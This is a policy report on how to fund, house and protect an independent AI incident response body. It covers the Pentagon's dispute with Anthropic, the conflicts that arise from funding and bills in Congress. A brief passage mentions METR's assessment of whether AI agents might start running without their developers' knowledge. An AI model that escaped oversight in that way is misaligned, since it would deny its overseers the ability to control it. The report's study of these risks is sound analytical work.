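The written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who later took charge of designing the government's system for AI incident reports. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, that it wanted a say in operational decisions, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. Anthropic replied that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. It also said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

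The Pentagon's supporters think the courts should defer to it. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A commander could reasonably worry about that even if the supplier did not intend sabotage.

Two courts have reached opposite results, under different procurement laws:

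- In California, the district court blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. It also noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.
- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

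On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

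The Washington judges' reasoning could affect incident reports, although neither case was about them. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later ruled for the Pentagon suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of a supplier might be enough to justify treating that supplier as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon could justify another designation by citing a company's own candid incident report as evidence that its model behaved unpredictably. Officials who depend on a supplier's model could also be biased in the supplier's favor, since they have a reason to play down the model's failures.

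There is no public evidence that Michael has used an incident report against a supplier, and the Pentagon still needs to know when a model it uses has gone wrong. A civilian body could grade each incident first and then send the Pentagon what it needs as a customer. Officials could still use the information in a contract dispute, but they would no longer control the original finding.

### Remedies

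Governments have tried several safeguards for software flaws, though not all in one place.

| Remedy | What governments have tried | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian secretariat | The US has kept the secretariat at the NSA | No test of a civilian alternative in either country |
| Presumption of disclosure | Both countries have one | Officials decide in secret when an exception applies |
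| Deadlines | The US limits the time for each step, and both countries repeat their reviews | Neither sets a date when secrecy must end |
| Outside audit | IPCO oversees the British process, and US officials report to Congress | The public can't see how many flaws either government keeps |
| Separate handling of outsiders' reports | The NCSC keeps them out of the equities process | GCHQ can still use a flaw it found itself |

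In 2016, two former White House cyber officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, proposed moving the American secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security. The PATCH Act, introduced after WannaCry, would have written the board into law and made the homeland security secretary its chair, but Congress did not pass it. A civilian secretariat would control the records and could tell Congress how many flaws the government had kept secret, though it would not outvote the intelligence agencies.

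An AI incident response body could set a stricter deadline, telling the developer and the maker of any faulty software as soon as it confirmed a weakness, before consulting an intelligence agency. An agency that wanted to delay a wider warning would have to persuade a board with a civilian chair, and the delay would end automatically after, say, 14 days. CERT/CC's default of publishing after 45 days shows that a response body can work with a fixed date. The agencies would object that they might lose a valuable source of intelligence before anyone had assessed it. They could still look for weaknesses themselves, but they could not exploit those that developers and victims had reported so that they would be fixed.

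## Whether developers' money biases the body

Developers' money could reach an AI incident response body at any of the private hosts, and its staff would then be investigating the companies that pay them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies, rather than taxpayers, should pay for outside checks on their products, because the companies create the risks, know the most about them and keep the profits. All four writers belong to an AI evaluation foundation, so they have an interest in evaluators being well funded.

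The opposing view is that a body paid by developers becomes reluctant to criticize them. Kalkar and colleagues themselves give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that couldn't get a top rating from one agency could try another.

Both views can be right, because the risk of bias depends mostly on who sets the payment, who collects it and who can withhold it. A developer that chooses its investigator, negotiates the fee and can end the contract can punish an unwelcome finding immediately, whereas a developer that pays a fee fixed by law can only lobby to change the law.

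### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. According to auditors and plants, a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees ($200–300), less than the price of taking the measurements.

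Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for two years, 2009 and 2010. They took all the plants in two industrial regions that private firms had to audit, and randomly assigned about half to the new system. After they removed plants that turned out to be ineligible, 233 were in the new system and 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

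- Assignment: the researchers randomly chose an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- Payment: a central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Back-checks: engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

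Late in the second year, the researchers also ran surprise back-checks at plants in the old system, where 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining.

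Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity unless it was far over the limit, so honest audits put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of punishment. Developers might respond less to an incident response body whose findings carried no penalty.

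The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers had too few plants to test each change separately. The back-checks alone might have deterred some cheating, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. The central pool also held money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the trial did not test a levy on the plants.

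Duflo and colleagues think the parts work best together. For instance, paying auditors from a central pool would do little if plants could still choose a friendly auditor. An AI incident response body could copy most of these measures. Its managers would assign investigators and pay them fixed salaries, and a second team would regrade a random fifth of closed cases from the original logs.

### Bond ratings and drug fees

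In 1974 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. They rose only for issuers S&P had more reason to please, because it expected higher fees from them or their credit was weaker.

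Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, possibly because companies share more information with an agency they pay. Charging investors instead does not remove the risk of bias, because they have preferences too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that these preferences can bias the ratings investors pay for. If insurers funded an AI incident response body, they might similarly prefer findings that let them refuse claims.

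The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs can go on sale, is an example of a public regulator funded partly by the companies it regulates. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid it fees to speed up its reviews. The Conversation's *Why is the FDA funded in part by the companies it regulates?* puts these and similar fees at 45% of the FDA's budget, and at 65% of its spending on regulating human drugs.

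The fees came with deadlines, and the FDA risks losing the money if it doesn't decide a certain share of applications on time, according to FDAnews' *PDUFA Deadlines May Undermine Drug Safety, Expert Says*. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had significantly more safety problems once on sale than drugs approved at other times, Claims Journal (2008) reported. This suggests that the deadlines caused the problems, and Congress could have attached the same deadlines to taxpayers' money.

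Studies of the fees' overall effect on safety have produced mixed results. Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014) describes a study led by Cassie Frank, which found that safety withdrawals and serious new warnings rose from about 21 to 27 per 100 drugs after 1992. In 2005, Ernst Berndt and colleagues had found no significant change in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so a modest increase would be hard to detect, and the rise in warnings could partly reflect closer monitoring of drugs already on sale. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals brought benefits worth at least 140,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that were later withdrawn.

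Drug companies have more influence over the terms of the fees they pay the FDA than over any single FDA decision. The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and the FDA negotiates each new agreement with the industry. A National Academies passage cites a proposal to remove the expiry date to weaken the industry's bargaining power. David Kessler, the former FDA commissioner who helped set up the fees, said in POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached* that the fees had made the agency stronger on balance, but that "subtle biases and effects could creep into the system".

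A levy for AI incidents should have no expiry date, and developers should not negotiate the body's performance targets. A target of closing every case within 30 days, for example, could push investigators to accept a developer's first explanation.

### Five ways to raise the money

| Design | Who sets and collects the money | Who can threaten it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary dues | Members agree the amount and the body collects it | Any large member | By the next payment date |
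| Compulsory levy | A law or regulator sets the formula and the body collects | Lawmakers, courts, or a developer that refuses to pay | Usually months or years |
| Levy with a publicly approved budget | The body proposes a budget, an agency approves it and the body collects | The agency, as well as lawmakers and courts | At the next annual approval |
| Endowment | Donors give once and trustees invest the money | Financial markets and careless trustees | Usually years |
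| Fees per service | The body or its customer sets a price for each case | Any customer that can go elsewhere | At the next case |

Voluntary dues are the easiest to start because they need no law. The International Accord, under which clothing brands pay for safety programmes in textile factories, charges its members on a sliding scale. This is fair to small members, but it makes the body depend more on the largest ones, which can leave as easily as the small ones. The Frontier Model Forum's three-year funding commitment delays a member's departure but doesn't prevent it.

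*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would probably begin with voluntary contributions, but its formula could also suit a compulsory levy. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at roughly $10–50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. Contributions would grow with the industry, but developers that rent their data centres could pay too little, because rent is usually not capital spending. A charge based on total computing costs would be harder to avoid.

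Requiring a public agency to approve the body's budget prevents the body from charging whatever it likes, but gives the agency influence over it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that oversees the auditors of listed US companies, works this way. Companies and brokers must pay its fees or face legal action, and the SEC approves its budget, much as FERC approves NERC's. Congress could cut off this money more easily than an audit firm could. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, though the Senate dropped the proposal.

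Mixing public and private money can combine their risks. The FDA may collect its drug fees only if Congress also provides a minimum amount of public money. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes this rule as a guard against fees replacing public funds, but it also means that a government cut can cost the agency its private income. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) warned that proposed budget cuts could force the FDA to return fees to companies.

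An endowment gives the best protection once someone has paid for it. Endowments usually spend 4–5% a year, so a body that spends $20 million a year would need $400–500 million. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a smaller version. Meta put $130 million into a trust to cover six years and has added money since. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back, but the board will eventually run out if Meta stops adding to it.

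Fees per service are the riskiest design when the developer picks the provider. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority partly avoids this when it orders a review of a financial firm, because it can choose the reviewer itself, though the firm still pays. If an AI body charged for each incident, developers might report less to avoid the fees, and the body would earn more by opening more cases. Kalkar and colleagues say evaluators should earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

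### If the largest payer leaves

As an illustration, suppose five developers fund a $20 million body. One pays $8 million, or 40%, and the other four pay $3 million each. The largest payer is angry about a report and stops paying on 1 January. This is what the body could spend each year afterwards, in millions of dollars:

| Arrangement | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary dues, paid monthly | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
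| Levy paid a year in advance, other developers' shares fixed | 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Levy paid a year in advance, other developers cover the gap | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Voluntary dues with a $20 million reserve | 20 | 20 | 16 | 12 |

If dues are voluntary, the body loses 40% of its income at once. If it protects the $3.75 million incident desk costed earlier, it has to cut its other spending by about half. The other four developers could fill the gap by paying $5 million each, two-thirds more than before, but each would know that the next critical report might be about its own agents.

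To escape the levy, a developer would have to stop making the models the law covers, move out of the law's reach or win in court. Payment in advance would give the body a year to adjust to the lost income, whether the money came from a levy or voluntary dues. After that year, the body would keep its budget only if the law let it collect more from the remaining developers.

A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the largest payer's $8 million share for two and a half years. Building it by saving 10% of income would take ten years, so developers would probably have to pay double in the first year. An $8 million reserve would be cheaper and would still cover that share for a year. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for incident response and repeat tests, with no funder veto over its use.

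The body could also cap any developer's share at 25%. The largest developer would then pay $5 million and the others $3.75 million each. Smaller developers might reasonably object to subsidising a larger rival, but the body would lose less if the largest payer left.

### Computing credits, model access and borrowed staff

An evaluator can refuse money from AI developers and still depend on them for other resources. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" to run their models. Brundage reports in *The Launch of AVERI* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered computing credits to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

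Credits for free model access can make an incident response body dependent on a developer, even if the developer gives up little to provide them. The body needs access to the model that caused an incident, and the developer may be the only one able to provide it. If the developer withdrew free access during an investigation, money from another source might not restore it.

METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with AI companies influenced the project. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and private information so that it could judge whether AI agents might start running without the companies' knowledge. METR let companies withdraw silently, contested relatively few of the redactions they wanted, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible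 nor particularly relevant.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. To its credit, METR disclosed all this, but its experience shows that refusing cash does not remove the pressure to stay on good terms with a developer. As with UK AISI, a legal right of access would ease that pressure, and so would an agreement that the developer couldn't cancel during a case.

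The body could buy ordinary computing at the market price and record any remaining gifts as income. For example, $2 million of free credits on top of a $20 million cash budget would count towards the donor's 25% cap. It could treat borrowed engineers the same way. They could explain how their employer's systems work, but they shouldn't grade its incidents or see its rivals' reports, because the employer would choose whom to send and could recall them.

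Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, follows a looser policy and accepts paid work from developers. Its page *Our funding* lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including tests of Google DeepMind's and xAI's models. Epoch AI says it seeks full editorial independence over work it can publish, and discloses its sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. These safeguards may be enough for a research group whose readers can check much of its work, but outsiders could rarely check an incident response body's work because developers' logs would be confidential.

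### Donors with a stake in developers

Charitable money can come from people who own shares in a developer or work for one. METR now refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. In an older fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was then open to gifts from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

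AVERI accepts such gifts. It had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026, some of it from current and former non-executive staff of AI developers, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Its founder, Miles Brundage, said these donors "would love to see more accountability". He may well be right, and critical employees are often among the first to notice a problem, but many of these donors probably own shares whose value could fall after a harsh report. AVERI also says that no single donor provides most of its funding. It is mainly a think tank, so it needs METR's stricter rule less than a body that investigates incidents does.

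Epoch AI depends much more on one donor. The foundation Coefficient Giving has provided about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in grants for which Epoch lists amounts. The foundation's main funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Another Epoch donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Epoch's funding page discloses its own investments in AI and semiconductor stocks but does not mention its donors' shareholdings.

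These links don't show that either man has tried to influence Epoch's work. A donor may also have invested in a company because he thought it took safety seriously. The larger risk for an incident response body is that a donor's wealth could depend on a company it investigates. A damaging finding could lower the share price and leave the donor with less to give, even if he never complained. Such a donor might also welcome harsh reports about the company's rivals.

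Existing rules on financial conflicts mostly cover auditors and evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they examine and that other members of the audit team disclose theirs. It also describes AEF-1, a standard that requires AI evaluators to disclose financial dependence. An incident response body should also ask major donors about their shares in AI developers and publish the answers. It could accept money from a developer's shareholder if the gift was small, or if it was paid in full at the start so that the donor could not withhold it over a particular case.

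## Whether government funding and mandates last

If the government funded an AI incident response body, the developers it investigates couldn't cut its budget after a harsh report. But the body would depend on whoever won the next election. A new government can dismiss the director, rewrite the mission or let a contract expire as part of general spending cuts, even if it has no quarrel with the body.

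### Four American programmes in 2025

CISA, the civilian agency that helps companies and public bodies defend their computers, shrank from about 3,400 employees in January 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of the year. Most of those who left had accepted offers to resign or retire early. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed cutting $495 million, about a sixth of the agency's budget, and reducing its funded posts from 3,732 to 2,649. The House appropriations committee preferred a cut of about $135 million. No other agency took over CISA's work. CISA still has a national role, and in autumn 2026 it helped write the guidance on control incidents and revised its incident form.

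The administration said CISA had strayed from its core mission into policing speech. Donald Trump also had an older grievance, because in November 2020 CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, had publicly vouched for the security of the presidential election Trump had just lost. Trump fired Krebs that month, and in April 2025 he ordered an investigation of Krebs and a review of CISA's work under him. An AI incident response body could face similar anger, even years later, if it published a finding that a president disliked.

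The Cyber Safety Review Board was probably the closest American model for an AI incident investigator. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members, a mix of officials and private experts, studied major cyberattacks. In 2024 they published a severe report on Microsoft's security failures. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including this board. That stopped the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into several American telephone companies. Because the order covered every committee, it doesn't show that anyone wanted to stop that inquiry in particular. The government does not appear to have appointed a new board.

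The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) warns state and local governments about cyberattacks. A nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security, runs it, and federal money made it free to members for two decades. In March 2025 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, cut about $10 million a year, roughly half of its funding for the centre, and it ended the rest on 30 September. The nonprofit spent more than $1 million a month of its own money to fill the gap, then started charging membership fees. CISA offered states grants and its own free services instead. The centre survived, but small towns with no security staff, which need the warnings more than most, may be unable to pay.

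The CVE catalogue of software flaws came within a day of losing its funding. MITRE runs it under a contract with CISA that was due to end on 16 April 2025. On 15 April MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the service might be interrupted, and that night CISA extended the contract by 11 months. Several board members then announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the catalogue, and in May the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database. Neither replaced the original, which security teams still use, and CISA kept funding MITRE after the extension ran out in March 2026.

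Apart from the grievance over Krebs, there is little evidence that officials made these cuts to punish a particular finding. A response body could therefore lose its funding even if its work is careful and offends nobody.

### How the US institute became CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to serve as industry's main contact in government. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, to match Trump's preference for "super intelligence", and neither name change required a vote in Congress.

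The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the job for less than a week. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, relays a Washington Post report that officials pushed him out because of his work for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and nobody gave a reason, according to Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

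By August the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress were asking why. Officials then asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The story relies on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Publication may have stopped because of political pressure, the lack of a permanent director, or a shift to classified work.

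Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closely with the president's staff could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre has not benefited from its distance from the White House. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and did not name CAISI among the federal bodies taking part. The centre's small budget had not grown by November.

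The Federation of American Scientists' plan for a larger centre, CAISI+, would also bring its director close to the president, but by statute. The director's duties would therefore be public, and Congress could ask whether the president had received a warning. An informal reporting line gives Congress much less to check. If CAISI handled incidents under the present arrangement, its staff might not know whether they could call a hospital before the White House had seen the report.

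### Britain's institute

The UK also changed its institute's remit in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told it to concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement came three days after Britain and the US declined to sign a declaration at an international AI summit in Paris, and some critics thought the government was trying to please the US government.

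The institute kept its funding, however. British spending reviews set departments' day-to-day budgets for several years at a time, and the June 2025 review runs until spring 2029. A manager can therefore offer an engineer a three-year post with some confidence, although chancellors sometimes reopen these plans and Parliament still approves the spending each year. UK AISI has worked under three prime ministers from two parties and survived the abolition of its parent department. It has kept publishing, including a report on its own mistakes.

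Britain's record is better than America's, but it is short and owes more to political agreement than to law. A minister could close UK AISI without asking Parliament to repeal anything. British law offers stronger models, such as the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances. It was set up by statute, and the chancellor can't dismiss its leaders without the consent of a committee of MPs. Parliament could protect the head of an AI incident response body in the same way.

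### Legal independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The US Congress used to protect some agencies by letting the president dismiss their leaders only "for cause", usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. On 29 June 2026, the Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner.

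The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. Anyone else who uses that power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. In the majority's view, the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding regulations, decides cases and sues companies. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

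An AI incident response body that could fine developers or order them to shut down a model would almost certainly fall under this ruling. A body that only received voluntary reports, analysed them and published warnings would have a better case for protection, because it would not enforce the law against anyone. The Court had earlier recognised an exception for expert boards without substantial executive power, but that exception came from the 1935 decision *Humphrey's Executor*, and the majority overruled whatever was left of it. Chief Justice Roberts did accept that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). His examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, which have little in common with an incident response body.

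The Court preserved the Federal Reserve's protection in a separate 5–4 decision the same day, *Trump v. Cook*. Congress could not extend that protection to the response body by housing it at the Federal Reserve. As the law firm Jones Day (2026) points out, the Court said that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

Congress could still try to protect a director lower in the hierarchy from dismissal. Lawyers call officials who work under a department head's supervision "inferior officers", and the Court has twice let Congress restrict the dismissal of some of them. The Congressional Research Service says *Slaughter* raises doubts about those precedents but does not settle the matter. A director appointed by the Commerce Secretary would probably be an inferior officer. But the president could still dismiss the secretary at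 will, and the secretary could control the director's budget.

The ruling also affects hosts outside government. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) lists FERC, which approves the power industry's reliability rules, among the agencies whose commissioners lose protection. If a similar commission supervised a self-regulatory organisation for AI, a president who disliked a reporting rule could replace the commissioners who had to approve it. The president cannot dismiss a university's staff, but a federal sponsor can stop commissioning their work.

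Congress can still regulate how an agency makes decisions. It can require Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for a decision (a quorum), a supermajority vote or public consultation. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that public consultation and a reasoned explanation for each change help protect an agency that revises its own rules from capture.

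A quorum requirement can prevent a board from acting in an emergency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which then lacked enough members to decide cases for most of the year. An AI incident response body should not need a quorum to send a warning. Congress could let staff publish reports by default and require a supermajority of the board to withhold one. A president could still replace the whole board, but that would take time and attract attention.

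### Which protections would have helped

| Protection | What it guards against | What it can't prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Closure by a minister's letter | Staff cuts, new leaders or repeal | The Cyber Safety Review Board had no statute and lost its members in a day; CISA had one and lost nearly a third of its staff |
| Multi-year money | A budget fight every year | A government that refuses to spend it | UK AISI has kept its funding through a change of prime minister |
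| Several funders | Collapse when one leaves | Joint withdrawal by agencies under one president | CVE depended on CISA and nearly stopped |
| Reserve | A sudden halt | A permanent loss of income | The Center for Internet Security covered MS-ISAC's gap for months |
| Charter that passes the work to another host | Loss of records, contacts and skills | A successor without money | CVE's would-be successor had no agreed right to take over |

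A statute is worth having because it makes abolishing the body slow and public. It should name the service the body must provide, such as answering reports at any hour. If it only creates an office, a government could comply while keeping too few staff to provide that service.

Multi-year funding is less secure in the US than in Britain. In August 2025 the White House announced that it would not spend $4.9 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved, shortly before the legal authority to spend it expired. The Supreme Court let it withhold about $4 billion of that while a lawsuit continued. Funds with no expiry date would be harder to cancel by waiting, although officials could still delay spending them.

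Having several funders makes funding more secure only if they don't all take orders from the same person. Suppose a federal agency, a group of states and an industry levy each paid $1.25 million a year towards the incident desk's $3.75 million budget. If the federal agency left, a reserve of $1.25 million would cover its share for a year. After that, the other two would have to pay $1.875 million each, or the desk would have to cut its hours. If three federal departments shared the cost instead, a single instruction from the White House could end all three payments.

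A handover charter is the cheapest protection and probably the most neglected. It would name a second host in advance and define what triggers the transfer, for example 30 days without funding. Moving an incident response body would be harder than moving CVE, whose records anyone may copy, because developers' reports would be confidential. Each developer would have to agree, when filing a report, that a named successor could receive it. The second host would also need staff who had practised with the system and a current list of contacts. The charter would work best if the first host were a university or nonprofit, because a federal agency usually can't give its confidential records to a private organisation without legal authority.

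None of these measures would keep the body candid, because even with full funding and a statute, its director could delay every awkward report. If the body regularly published case numbers and response times, outsiders could at least notice that something had changed, as they did when CAISI's evaluations stopped appearing.

### The bills in Congress

Several 2026 bills would give CAISSI the statute it lacks. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written the centre into law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would do the same and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced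 by House Science* (2026). Even if that bill passed, Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from developers, with heavier duties for larger ones (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The Hugging Face breach fell far below that threshold. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

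Progress has been slow. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. Three stronger proposals were on the table by early December, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

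- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally on the new version.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organisations to do the testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy.

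Any of these would make the government's role in AI safety harder to abolish, but the regulator would still not be independent in the old sense, because it would sit in a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not change that for a regulator with such powers.

A mandate can also weaken without anyone amending it. In June OpenAI proposed that CAISI test every frontier model before release, but that the developer could release the model if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. Khan points out that such a rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A president who disliked the rule could leave it in place and cut the centre's budget. Any law that gave an incident response body a deadline for objecting to a developer's findings would have the same flaw.

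The current bills lapse on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency power to halt a model, but most of the act's other measures would start only after 18 months. If it became law in June 2027, they would take effect in December 2028, a month before the next president takes office.

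## Whether the body that hears reports may also punish

Suppose an engineer tells an incident response body that she left an agent's internet access on by mistake. If a regulator could use her report to fine the company, her managers would prefer a vaguer report or none at all. But a body that never punishes anyone may find that a company has ignored the same warning three times and have no way to make the company act on it.

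*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power and rail. It finds that few systems try both to learn from mistakes and to hold companies responsible, because the two aims often call for opposite rules. It also cites some evidence in favour of involving an enforcer. Kesari (2023) found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general, possibly because companies became more careful.

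In American aviation, three agencies divide the work. NASA receives confidential reports of mistakes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and punishes people who break them.

### Why pilots would not report to the FAA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The following April the FAA invited pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report hazards to it. Most aviation organisations opposed the scheme, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). They had helped the FAA study near collisions a few years earlier, and believed it had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA had also promised immunity to people who reported near collisions, then withdrew the promise after about a year. Reports fell so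 sharply that the FAA abandoned that earlier scheme.

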